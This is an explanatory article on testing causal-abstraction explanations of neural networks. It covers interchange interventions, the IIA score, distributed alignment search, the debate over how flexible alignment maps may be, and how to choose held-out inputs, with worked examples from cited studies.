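# Testing causal explanations of neural networks on new inputs, edge cases and rival alignments

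## What a causal explanation of a network claims, and how it is scored

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Anyone who has the network can read all of those numbers and the weights that produce them, but a list of several billion multiplications explains very little to a person. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability look for shorter descriptions. They propose that the network carries out a small algorithm with a few named steps. Causal abstraction is a mathematical framework that specifies what must be true of the network for such a proposal to be correct.

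Suppose a network receives three whole numbers and outputs their sum. A natural guess is that it adds the first two, stores the result, and then adds the third. We can't tell from the network's answers whether this guess is right, because every correct way of adding three numbers gives the same answers. But the guess also implies that some group of numbers inside the network holds the partial sum, and that later layers use it as the partial sum. If so, changing those numbers should change the final answer in a predictable way. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to introduce a method for testing such guesses. The researcher writes down the algorithm, proposes where in the network each step takes place, and checks the proposal by experiment.

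### Causal models, interventions and alignments

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that sets its value from the values of the others. In the addition algorithm, the variables are the three inputs x, y and z, a partial sum S with the rule S = x + y, and an output with the rule S + z. A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are its neurons, the individual numbers in each layer, and its rules are the weights and the simple functions applied to those numbers. So the researcher has two causal models of very different sizes, and the small one, which is the proposed explanation, is called the high-level model.

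An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves every other rule unchanged. With inputs 1, 2 and 3, the algorithm outputs 6. Setting S to 9 changes the output to 12, because the last step still adds 3 to S.

To compare interventions on the two models, the researcher needs an alignment, which matches each high-level variable to a part of the network's internal state. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this by dividing the neurons into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable and one for neurons that correspond to nothing in the algorithm. A function for each variable's group translates the group's activity into a value of the variable, such as "S is 9".

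Nobody knows in advance what pattern of activity means "S is 9", so the interchange intervention copies the pattern from another run of the network. The researcher runs the network on a source input, such as (4, 5, 6), and records the activations at the place where S is supposed to be. The researcher then runs the network on a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), replaces the activations at the same place with the recorded ones, and lets the remaining layers finish. If that place holds the partial sum, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. An output of 6 would suggest that the place has no influence on the answer, and an output of 15 would suggest that it already holds the source's whole total.

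The same experiment works on real language models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weights language model, answers questions about months. In one example, the base is "two months after April" and the source is "six months after October". The swap replaces only the part of the base's internal state aligned with the starting month, using the corresponding part from the source. Without the swap, the correct answers are June for the base and April for the source. With it, the high-level model predicts December, two months after October.

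A probe, an older tool than the interchange intervention, is a small model trained to predict some quantity from a network's internal state. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Geiger and colleagues constructed a network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. An interchange intervention tests for such an effect directly.

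### The condition for a causal abstraction

The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network when two routes always lead to the same place. On one route the researcher intervenes on the network, lets it run, and translates the result into the terms of the algorithm. On the other, the researcher translates first and then makes the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. In symbols, with $\mathcal{L}$ for the network, $\mathcal{H}$ for the high-level model, $\tau$ for the translation that the alignment supplies, and $\omega(i)$ for the high-level counterpart of a network intervention $i$:

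$$\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_{i}(x)\big) \;=\; \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

The equation has to hold for every input $x$ and for every intervention that has a high-level counterpart, so one exception refutes the exact claim.

An explanation can meet this demanding condition and still be useless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any circuit (a part of a network that carries out some computation) satisfies the definition as an interpretation of itself. The aim is to meet the condition with a model small enough to understand.

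Whether the condition holds also depends on the alignment, which matches the algorithm's variables to parts of the network. When an intervention fails, the algorithm or the alignment may be wrong, and the failure alone is not enough to tell which. This matters a good deal when a computer searches for the alignment.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely meet the condition exactly, so researchers report how often they meet it. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts:

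$$\mathrm{IIA} \;=\; \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,\,s)\,\in\,P} \mathbf{1}\{\,N_{s\to b} = A_{s\to b}\,\}$$

Here $P$ is the set of base and source pairs under test. $N_{s\to b}$ is the network's output on base $b$ after the swap from source $s$, and $A_{s\to b}$ is the high-level model's output after the corresponding swap. The term in the sum is 1 when the outputs agree and 0 otherwise. If the high-level model has several intermediate variables, the researcher can test each one and average over them too.

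When the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing because it writes back the values already there. IIA then only measures how often the network and the algorithm give the same answer. If the algorithm solves the task, this is the network's ordinary accuracy on the task. IIA adds information beyond this only through pairs in which the two inputs differ.

Even then, IIA checks less than the full condition. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that the score uses only the high-level model's output under the intervention and ignores its variables, mechanisms and causal graph. Two algorithms that predict the same outputs for all the swaps tested will therefore get the same score, however differently they work inside.

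The number of possible tests also grows quickly. Geiger and colleagues work through a task with four objects, each with one of three shapes. This gives 81 inputs and 6,561 ordered pairs of base and source. Setting two variables at once from two separate sources gives 531,441 combinations. When the inputs are sentences, there are too many combinations to test them all, so researchers test a sample, and the score depends on the rule they use to choose it.

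### A network with perfect answers and an imperfect score

A very small example shows how ordinary accuracy and IIA come apart. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, built a network for the logical "and": it takes two inputs, p and q, each True (1) or False (0), and should output True only when both are True. It has two internal neurons:

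$$H_1 = 0.45\,p + 0.05\,q \qquad\quad H_2 = 0.05\,p + 0.5\,q$$

The network adds the two, subtracts 1, and outputs True if the result is above zero. It is right on all four inputs.

| p, q | H₁ | H₂ | H₁ + H₂ − 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, True | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | True |
| True, False | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | False |
| False, True | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | False |
| False, False | 0 | 0 | −1 | False |

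The proposed explanation stores p in a variable V₁ and q in a variable V₂, then outputs "V₁ and V₂". The alignment matches V₁ to H₁ and V₂ to H₂, which looks reasonable because H₁ depends mostly on p and H₂ mostly on q.

If the base is (False, True) and the source is (True, False), swapping V₁ in the algorithm makes it True. V₂ is still True from the base, so the output should be True. In the network, the same swap changes H₁ to 0.45 and leaves H₂ at 0.50. The total is −0.05, so the output is False.

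Four bases and four sources make 16 ordered pairs, and with two variables to swap there are 32 interchange interventions. The algorithm predicts False for 24 of them, and the network outputs False every time. It predicts True for the other eight. Half of those are swaps of V₁:

| Base | Source | H₁ (from source) | H₂ (from base) | Total − 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, True | True, True | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | True |
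| False, True | True, True | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | False |
| True, True | True, False | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | False |
| False, True | True, False | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 | False |

Only the top row matches the prediction, and its source is identical to the base, so the swap changes nothing. Swapping V₂ produces the same pattern. Six of the 32 interventions fail, so the IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%.

The cause is that each neuron depends slightly on the variable the other is supposed to record. H₁ is supposed to record p, but when p is True, its value is 0.50 or 0.45 depending on q. H₂ is supposed to record q, but it also varies with p. The network outputs True on (True, True) only because these two small effects together push the total over the threshold. No input produces the state H₁ = 0.45, H₂ = 0.50, so running the network normally on every possible input never exposes the problem.

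The score is also less impressive than it sounds, because a network that output False after every swap would get 24 out of 32, or 75%. This network succeeds on two of the eight swaps that should produce True, and both are trivial.

### Learning the alignment

In the example above somebody chose the alignment by hand, one neuron per variable. Real networks seldom store things so tidily. A single neuron can take part in representing several concepts, and a single concept can be spread over many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show what goes wrong with another two-neuron network for "and". It computes

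$$H_1 = p\cos 20^\circ - q\sin 20^\circ \qquad\quad H_2 = p\sin 20^\circ + q\cos 20^\circ$$

and outputs True when the two add up to more than 1.8. The internal state is the input turned through 20 degrees. Again the network is right on all four inputs, and again the neuron-by-neuron alignment fails: with base (False, True) and source (True, True), swapping H₁ gives a total of about 1.54 where the algorithm predicts True. Going through all 32 swaps turns up one more failure, the same pair with the roles exchanged and H₂ swapped, so the IIA is 93.75%.

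In this case, though, the alignment causes the low score. If the researcher rotates the internal state back by 20 degrees before swapping, the first coordinate is exactly p and the second is exactly q. Swapping and then rotating forward by 20 degrees puts the network in exactly the state it would have had for the mixed input, which it answers correctly. The IIA rises to 100% without any change to the network.

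The same paper introduces distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds such a rotation automatically. An alignment map is the function that re-expresses the internal state so that each variable has its own part. In DAS, this map is a rotation. DAS works as follows.

1. Run the network on a base and a source input, and record the internal state of each at a chosen layer, $h_b$ and $h_s$.
2. Rotate both states with the same matrix. Each new coordinate is a mixture of the old neurons, and the rotation loses no information.
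3. Replace a chosen set of $k$ coordinates in the rotated base state with those from the rotated source state.
4. Rotate the result back, and let the rest of the network run on it.
5. Compare the output with the one that the high-level model predicts for this swap, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent so that the predicted output becomes more likely.

The computer repeats this over many pairs. Steps 2 to 4 fit in one line. If $R$ is a matrix whose $k$ columns are the directions that stand for the variable (perpendicular to one another and of length 1), the state after the swap is

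$$h' \;=\; h_b + R\,R^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$$

The base state moves to the source's values along those $k$ directions and stays put along all the others.

People also use gradient descent to train networks, but in DAS it changes only the rotation. The network's weights and the high-level model stay frozen, so when the score rises, it is because the researcher has found a better place to look in the same network. In the 2022 paper, Geiger and colleagues instead kept the alignment fixed and trained the weights of the leaky "and" network on one failed swap. After a single update, the IIA rose from 81.25% to 100% because the network itself had changed.

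The choice of alignment can greatly affect IIA. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to classify whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. The best alignment a brute-force search found between its variables and groups of individual neurons had an IIA of 0.60, while DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 1.00.

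Researchers using DAS must choose the layer and the number of dimensions $k$ themselves, and they usually try several values of each. Feucht and colleagues fitted rotations at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B for each variable in their months task, with $k$ from 1 to 8. They used 3,584 pairs of prompts for fitting and set aside 512 for testing. At layer 18, with eight dimensions, the test IIA was 93.4% for the starting month and 97.5% for the number of months to add.

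### What a good score leaves open

DAS adjusts the alignment to make the network's outputs agree with the high-level model's predictions, and IIA measures that same agreement. A high IIA on the examples used for fitting is therefore partly a result of the search, and it is hard to tell from the score how much of it is.

The match may not hold on new inputs. The scores that Geiger and colleagues report for the matching-pairs task come from the training data, and each is the best of three runs. Testing on held-out pairs is better, but those pairs can still be made of inputs used in the fitting. The months task has 288 prompts, of which Llama-3.1-8B answers about 65% correctly, and Feucht and colleagues drew their pairs from the correct ones. They built thousands of pairs from fewer than 200 prompts, so the 512 test pairs are almost certainly new combinations of prompts already used in the fitting.

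Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bucketing the Good Apples* that a single IIA figure gives little information about where in the input space an explanation holds. For example, the leaky "and" network's overall 81.25% combined a perfect score on the swaps that should give False with a very low score on those that should give True. If a test sample contains few of the inputs on which an explanation fails, those failures will barely lower the average.

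Even when an explanation passes both kinds of test, another alignment, perhaps to a different algorithm, may score as well. Geiger and colleagues found an example in a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. DAS found a part of the model's internal state that behaved, with an IIA of 1.00, like a variable for whether one word entails another, as "taxi" entails "car". A second rotation then split that part into separate records of the two words, with an IIA of 0.98, and they concluded that the model was storing the two words rather than the relation between them. Freer alignment maps allow more of these rival explanations, and with arbitrary non-linear maps, any network can be matched to any algorithm. Restricting the maps to linear ones does not remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found linear alignments that do well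 on held-out inputs, which were not used in fitting, by joining two directions in the internal state that the network itself does not connect.

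## Choosing how flexible the alignment may be

Before fitting an alignment, a researcher must decide which functions may serve as the alignment map. The strictest option matches each variable to a group of individual neurons. DAS allows any rotation. The definition of a causal abstraction permits much more. It only requires the map to be invertible, so that after the swap the researcher can turn the new description back into an internal state and run the rest of the network on it. Even a second neural network can serve as the map if it is invertible.

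A flexible map can find variables that the network stores in complicated ways, but it can also carry out the algorithm itself, so that the network does little more than output the answer. IIA can be perfect in both cases.

### How a map can do the network's work

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small circuit that illustrates the danger. It solves the matching-pairs task, with 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The natural algorithm has the variables B₁ (1 if the first pair is equal) and B₂ (1 if the second pair is equal). The circuit's two internal numbers are D₁, which records whether the first pair is equal, and D₂, which is the final answer. The circuit computes D₂ directly from all four objects and then outputs it, so D₁ has no effect on the output.

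D₁ and D₂ together determine both of the algorithm's variables, since B₁ equals D₁ and B₂ is 1 exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. This mapping is invertible, so it qualifies as an alignment map, even though it would be odd to say that this circuit runs the natural algorithm.

Suppose the base has an unequal first pair and an equal second pair, so the answer is 0 and the circuit stores (D₁, D₂) = (0, 0). In the source, both pairs are equal, and the circuit stores (1, 1). If B₁ comes from the source, the algorithm has two equal pairs and predicts 1. Copying D₁ by itself gives the state (1, 0), and the circuit still outputs 0, as expected, because D₁ has no influence on the output. With the map, however, the base becomes (B₁, B₂) = (0, 1), the swap changes it to (1, 1), and translating back gives D₂ = 1. The circuit now outputs 1, as the algorithm predicts, but only because the map computed that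 answer during the translation.

No linear map can do this. A swap through a linear map shifts the base state by an amount that depends only on the source state minus the base state. That difference is (1, 0) both when the base is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 0), and when the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). But the algorithm requires D₂ to rise from 0 to 1 in the first case and fall from 1 to 0 in the second, and the same shift can't do both.

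### Any algorithm, any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a trick of this kind is always available. If the alignment map may be any invertible function of each layer's state, then every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction, under interchange interventions, of every network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts and digital images qualify.
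2. Different inputs produce different internal states at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible output has at least one internal state that makes the network give it, without a tie.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one number to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

These conditions are mild. There is also a proof that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, meets the second with probability 1 when its weights are random, if rounding is ignored. The third can fail in language models with very large vocabularies, though apparently it seldom does. Anyone who wants to explain how a network solves a task will normally pick a network that meets the last two conditions.

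The addition example, with its partial sum S = x + y, shows why the theorem holds. Because the inputs are countable and a real number can take uncountably many values, there is a map under which every coordinate of the new description uniquely identifies the whole input. The coordinate that stands for S therefore determines the correct value of S.

Swapping that coordinate, with base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), produces a mixture in which one coordinate has the serial number of (4, 5, 6) and the others have the serial number of (1, 2, 3). No ordinary run of the network produces such a mixture, so the map may translate it back into any internal state that is not already in use. The algorithm predicts 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. By the third condition, some internal state makes the network output 12, and because the network is continuous, so do all the states very close to it. There is therefore always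 an unused state that gives 12, and the map can assign it to this mixture.

A rival algorithm that stores only x would predict 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. A map for that algorithm would send the same mixture to a state that outputs 9. Without an intervention, the network's output is unchanged, and it is correct by the fifth condition. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

The map in the proof is a look-up table with an entry for every combination of inputs, which Sutter and colleagues describe as an extreme form of overfitting. Geiger and colleagues connect the result to a much older philosophical dispute. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that implementing a computation is trivial if it requires only some mapping from physical states to computational ones. Many philosophers replied that a proper account of implementation would add causal requirements. Interchange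 interventions are causal requirements, but the theorem shows that they do not block the objection when the mapping is unrestricted.

### Searching for such maps in a small network

Gradient descent may not find a map even if one is proven to exist. Sutter and colleagues therefore ran the search with three classes of map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and the search picks the best group of them. The linear map is the rotation used in DAS. The non-linear map is a reversible network, whose layers can be undone exactly.

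They began with the matching-pairs task, which they call hierarchical equality. Each object was a list of four numbers, and the network had three layers of 16 neurons and answered over 99% of inputs correctly. They tested three algorithms. The first is the natural algorithm, with a variable for each pair, the second stores only whether the left pair is equal, and the third copies the first object and does everything else in a single step. For each algorithm, they fitted the maps to 1,280,000 swaps and tested them on 10,000 new ones.

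When the alignment map was a rotation, the two algorithms about equality fitted much worse in the third layer than in earlier layers, as in the original DAS study by Geiger and colleagues. A researcher could reasonably take this drop as evidence of where the network handles each pair, but it disappeared when the map was a ten-layer reversible network, which gave close to perfect IIA in every layer.

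They then repeated the search on networks with random weights. The most complex maps still reached an IIA of over 80% on new swaps, so testing on fresh inputs drawn at random from the same distribution did not prevent this misleading result. The finding is more troubling in practice than the theorem, which does not cover untrained networks because they do not solve the task.

IIA can exceed the network's ordinary accuracy because the map determines the internal state after almost every swap. The network's own wrong answer remains only when the source and base have the same internal state, which random sampling rarely produces. This suggests an easy check, which is to compare the two scores on the same inputs. If the IIA is well above the accuracy, the map is supplying answers that the network does not have. In the language-model experiments described below, even rotations sometimes scored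 higher than the model's accuracy.

Sutter and colleagues also ran an experiment on two networks whose algorithms were known. The task was to compute "(a and b) or (b and c)", where a, b and c are each true when a given pair of objects is equal. One algorithm stores "a and b" and "b and c". Another stores "b" and "a or c", and gives the same final answers. They trained one network to keep the first algorithm's variables in fixed neurons of its second layer, and another to do the same for the second algorithm. They then fitted alignments for both algorithms to both networks.

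| Variables the network was built to store | Map | IIA for the built-in algorithm | IIA for the other algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a and b", "b and c" | Neurons or rotation | About 1.00 | About 0.75 |
| b, "a or c" | Neurons or rotation | About 1.00 | About 0.65 |
| Either set | Reversible network | Close to 1.00 | Close to 1.00 |

The restricted maps identified the right algorithm, unlike the reversible network. This is good evidence that restricting the map helps, although the design favours simple maps because they match variables to individual neurons, which is where training put the variables.

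### Memorizing a thousand swaps

For the algorithm that copies the first object, all three classes of map scored around 50% on the test swaps, about the same as guessing on a yes-or-no task. This is puzzling because the theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist.

Sutter and colleagues looked at the scores on the fitting data to find out why. With the usual 1,280,000 swaps, the reversible network did not score above 0.55 even on the swaps used to fit it. When they fitted it to only 1,000 swaps, it scored over 0.99 on those. The task, the algorithm and the class of map were the same in both runs, but the map had only enough capacity to memorize the smaller set.

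They also checked whether the network had lost the identity of the first object. It had not, since in ten repetitions no two of 1,280,000 random inputs shared an internal state. But the network pushes inputs with the same answer very close together. In the third layer, the closest inputs with the same answer were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest with different answers were about 0.09 apart. Before the first layer, those distances were 0.085 and 0.17. To treat the first object as a stored variable, the map has to separate states that the network has nearly merged.

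So real maps are weaker than the theorem's look-up table, and some false alignments that score well on a small fitting set fail on a large one. An IIA of 0.99 on the fitting data means very little unless the number of swaps is large compared with what the map could memorize. A low score there may only mean that the map was too small or that the optimization went badly.

### New sentences and new names

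The experiments on language models used a task called indirect object identification. In a typical sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm under test has one intermediate variable, the order of the names. In the order ABBA, as here, the second person gives something to the first, so the answer is A, while in the order ABAB the answer is B. If the base is the mango sentence and the source has the order ABAB, replacing the base's value of this variable with the source's should change the answer from Juana to Kristi.

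Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models, a family of open language models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learn the task, but the reversible network found near-perfect alignments in the middle layer of untrained models of all four sizes. It did less well on the fully trained versions of the two smallest models. One possible reason is that the internal states of such small models come to point in similar directions late in training, making it harder for the reversible network to extract the information it needs.

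The model with 410 million parameters began to acquire the task at around step 3,000 of training. An eight-layer reversible network had an IIA close to 1 at every checkpoint, including the random starting point, so its score did not indicate whether the model could do the task. The rotation's score rose roughly as the model's performance did and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

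In these tests, the fitting data and the test data used the same names but had no sentences in common. In an appendix, the researchers used one set of names for fitting and a different set for testing, again with the 410-million-parameter model.

| Model | Names in the test | Rotation | Reversible network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Same as in fitting | No good alignment | Near-perfect IIA |
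| Untrained | New | No alignment found | No alignment found |
| Fully trained | Same as in fitting | Nearly perfect IIA | Perfect IIA |
| Fully trained | New | Fairly high IIA | Perfect IIA |

The main text describes the maps as failing on new names in general, but the results in the appendix show a failure only for the untrained model. The narrower result is more useful, because changing the names separated a model that had learned the task from one that had not, even with a map flexible enough to fit both.

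In the untrained model, the map had plausibly learned which internal states lead to which particular names, so it had no entries for names that were not in its training data. In the trained model, the map only has to change the order of the names, and the model's later layers can supply the right name. This result comes from one model size and one layer. Testing on new names also rules out only one kind of memorizing, and researchers can hold out other things besides names.

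### The case for linear maps, and the case against

Most work on language models uses linear maps. Geiger and colleagues list studies that use them to locate variables in arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, grammar and several other areas. These studies are weaker evidence about how networks store information than they look, because they assumed linear storage from the start. They show that linear maps often find something, but not what those maps miss.

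A better argument for linear maps is that each layer begins by multiplying its inputs by weights and adding them up, so the next layer can easily use information in linear form. A variable that takes a ten-layer network to extract may be present but unavailable to the layers that would need it. Linear maps also rule out alignments like the one in the two-number circuit, where the same difference between source and base had to produce opposite effects.

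Prediction also provides some evidence. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how a model would behave on variants of a task. In one variant, a model that can judge whether a price lies between two numbers receives the price in a different currency.

However, networks compute non-linear functions and may not store every variable linearly. Róbert Csordás and colleagues (2024) found a clear exception when they trained small recurrent networks, which process one symbol at a time, to repeat sequences. In these "onion" representations, the direction of a vector stores which symbol occurred, and its size stores the position. When a symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie along the same line, so no linear map can give each position its own part of the vector. A model trained on the board game Othello seemed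 to be another exception until later work found that it represents the board linearly.

DAS can handle some representations that people describe as non-linear. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A circle fits in a plane, and a helix fits in a few dimensions. With a rotation that isolates those dimensions, DAS can swap them all at once, as long as the researcher has not limited the variable to a single direction.

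Researchers disagree about how strongly this evidence supports non-linear maps. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable in a pretrained large language model that has turned out to have a non-linear realization. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues count both the onions and the helix among growing evidence for non-linear encoding, which they think justifies non-linear maps. The two positions are partly compatible, because information can lie on a curved shape and still respond correctly to a linear swap. The evidence for curved shapes is much stronger than the evidence for variables that a linear swap can't change correctly.

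The deeper disagreement is about what to conclude from an unrestricted match. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues call causal abstraction vacuous without an assumption about how networks encode information. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm even under a very contrived map, because anyone who has the map can control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation, because people want explanations that hold for untried inputs, and a contrived map is unlikely to extend to them. They expect the right restriction to depend on the kind of network and task.

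Neither side offers a principle that selects linear maps in advance. Sutter and colleagues say the training curves in Pythia incline them towards the linear account, but admit they can't justify this formally. Still, a map that is too free is worse than one that is too strict. With too strict a map, a correct algorithm may get a low score, but the researcher can still accurately report finding no linear alignment. Too free a map gives wrong algorithms high scores, and the researcher can't detect the error from the scores. A linear map is therefore the sensible default when there is no specific evidence of non-linear storage.

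### Fixing the map and running the baselines

"Linear" still leaves a choice to make. With a rotation, a swap measures the difference between source and base along a direction and moves the base along that same direction. An invertible linear map may also stretch and skew the space, and for a single dimension its swap has the form

$$h' = h_b + u\,\big(w\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big), \qquad w\cdot u = 1$$

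A linear alignment that isn't restricted to rotations can measure along one direction, $w$, and move the base along another, $u$. This makes it easier to connect things that the network keeps separate, although *Parasite Features* shows that rotations can do this too. A rotation is safer unless there is a reason to expect skewed directions.

The number of dimensions $k$ also controls flexibility. In the Pythia experiments, the swapped part was half of the internal state. Rotations are restricted in form but still have many adjustable parameters. Llama-3.1-8B represents each token (a word or piece of a word) with 4,096 numbers, so choosing an eight-dimensional subspace means setting 8 × (4,096 − 8) = 32,704 independent parameters. In their months task, Feucht and colleagues fitted subspaces of that size to 3,584 pairs of prompts.

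Researchers should write down the class of map, the layers, the values of $k$ and the training budget before looking at any scores. Otherwise it is too easy to keep making the map more flexible until the favoured algorithm fits. The class of map is also part of the claim being tested. If the map is a rotation, a high IIA supports the claim that the network runs the algorithm and stores its variables linearly, and a low IIA is evidence against that combined claim.

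Even with a default map, plotting IIA against the map's flexibility is more informative than reporting one score. The search can be run with single neurons, then with rotations of increasing $k$, then with reversible networks of one, two, four and eight layers. For the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the eight-layer network would score near the maximum whether or not the model had been trained, while the rotation and the reversible networks of one or two layers would approach that score only as the model's training advanced.

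The most direct baseline for this comparison is the same architecture with random weights. The search on the random network should use the same data, maps and number of training steps as the search on the trained network. In the untrained 31-million-parameter Pythia model, the fitting error stayed flat between roughly 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then suddenly dropped, so anyone who stopped at step 5,000 would have wrongly concluded that the map could not fit an untrained model.

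Testing several random seeds is necessary for a similar reason. Sutter and colleagues trained alignments for five versions of the 410-million-parameter model that differed only in their seeds. One version learned the task, but the search found no good alignment for it, and they attributed this to poor optimization. So a single failed search on the baseline is weak evidence that no alignment exists.

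An untrained network also lacks most of the structure that training creates, so it won't reveal a false alignment that depends on this structure. A control task tests for these alignments by keeping the trained network and changing the labels. Control tasks come from earlier research on probes, where researchers never fully settled the same argument about flexibility. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) applied them to causal methods, following an earlier design by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues.

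One study used 29 grammar tasks. In one of them, the network should continue a sentence with "he" or "she" depending on a noun. In the control version, the search for an alignment has to make the network say "dog" wherever "he" would be right and "give" wherever "she" would be right. The sentences are divided in the same way, but a network would not have learned to connect gender with these two words. Any success on the control task must therefore come from the search itself.

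Arora and colleagues measured how much a swap shifted the network's odds from the base's word to the source's word, on a logarithmic scale where 0 means no effect. They compared DAS with a linear probe, which supplies a direction for the swap without using the network's outputs. Their "selectivity" score is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control task, calculated at each place in the network and then averaged.

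| Pythia model | Effect, DAS | Effect, probe | Selectivity, DAS | Selectivity, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 410 million | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.96 | 4.20 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

DAS is far ahead on the raw effect at every model size. After the correction its lead disappears, and the probe is more selective in all six models with at least 160 million parameters. All of these swaps used a single direction, the least flexible form of DAS, and the researchers tested them on held-out examples. DAS also found some effect in a Pythia model with random, untrained weights, so the baselines are necessary for linear maps too.

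For an explanation scored with IIA, the equivalent control keeps the high-level model's variables and replaces its output labels with arbitrary ones. For each class of map, a researcher would report the IIA on the real task, on the untrained network and on the control task. Researchers have no agreed standard for how far the first score should exceed the other two. If the baselines come close to the real score, the researcher can choose a less flexible class of map, or keep the same class and make the test harder by changing what the held-out inputs share with the inputs used for fitting, as the new names did.

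## Choosing which inputs to hold out

A held-out test can reveal that a map has memorized certain features of its inputs, such as names, only if those features are new in the test. In the untrained Pythia model, a flexible map passed on new sentences and failed on new names, even though both tests used held-out inputs. Researchers therefore need to decide, before any fitting, which features of the inputs to keep out of the search.

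Suppose a language model completes "Paris is in the country of" with "France". The proposed explanation is that the model looks up the city's country, stores it in a subspace of its internal state, and reads the answer from there. If so, replacing the subspace's value in a base sentence about Paris with its value from a source sentence about Tokyo should change the answer to "Japan". There are at least six ways to make the test inputs new, listed here roughly from weak to strong.

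| What is new in the test | What the map can't have memorized | What it may still have memorized |
|---|---|---|
| Pairings of old inputs | The right output for each pair | The country that goes with each sentence |
| Sentences, made from old cities and old templates | Whole sentences | The country that goes with each city name |
| Entities, such as a city absent from the fitting | City names | A code for each country, and habits of the wording |
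| Templates, such as a differently worded question | The wording and the position of the city in it | City names, if the cities are old |
| Values of the variable, such as a country absent from the fitting | A code for each country | Which answer words to promote in this task |
| Tasks, such as asking for the city's currency | The answer words of the original task | Quirks that the two tasks share |

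New entities and new templates test different things, so an alignment that passes one test still needs the other. A good split often combines several rows. The last two rows also extend the claim being tested. If a researcher claims only that the model uses a country variable when someone asks for the country, the alignment's failure on currencies doesn't count against that claim.

### New pairs made from old inputs

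Interchange interventions make it easy to hold out less than one intends, because each test uses two inputs, and a new pair can combine inputs already used in fitting. In the months task from Feucht and colleagues, each of the roughly 187 usable prompts appears about 38 times on average in the fitting pairs, so a list with one entry per prompt would be enough to pass on every possible pair.

The remedy is to split the inputs first, then build pairs within each group. Dividing 187 prompts into 150 for fitting and 37 for testing gives 22,350 fitting pairs and 1,332 test pairs. Another 11,100 pairs combine prompts from both groups. These don't belong in the held-out score, but they can help diagnose a failure. If only the source is new, the map has to extract the variable from an unfamiliar state, and if only the base is new, it has to insert a familiar value into one.

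Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, split the inputs before pairing them. For four of their five tasks, they set aside 2,048 inputs for fitting, 1,024 for choosing settings and 1,024 for testing. They then drew 10,000 fitting pairs from the 1,024 fitting inputs that the model answered correctly.

The middle group matters because researchers can also leak information. Anyone who tries 30 layers and reports the one with the best test score has used the test inputs to choose the alignment. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) uses three banks of pairs to prevent this: one to find candidate locations, one to choose the settings, and one to score the final choice. But the banks guard against memorized inputs only if no input appears in more than one of them.

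### New entities and new templates

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a dataset that separates these two kinds of novelty. It covers five types of entity, including 3,552 cities with 150 templates and 928 Nobel laureates with 100. Each entity has several attributes, such as a city's country, language and continent. The Entity setting splits the entities randomly, with half for fitting, a quarter for development and a quarter for testing, and uses the same templates throughout. The Context setting splits the templates in the same proportions and uses the same entities throughout.

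Their score is the average of two success rates. One is how often a swap changes the attribute it should change, and the other is how often it leaves the other attributes alone. An intervention that did nothing would therefore score about 50, since it would fail every test of the first kind and pass every test of the second. These are some of the results for Llama2-7B:

| Method | New entities | New templates |
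|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole state at the chosen token | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS, also trained to leave other attributes alone | 60.1 | 65.6 |

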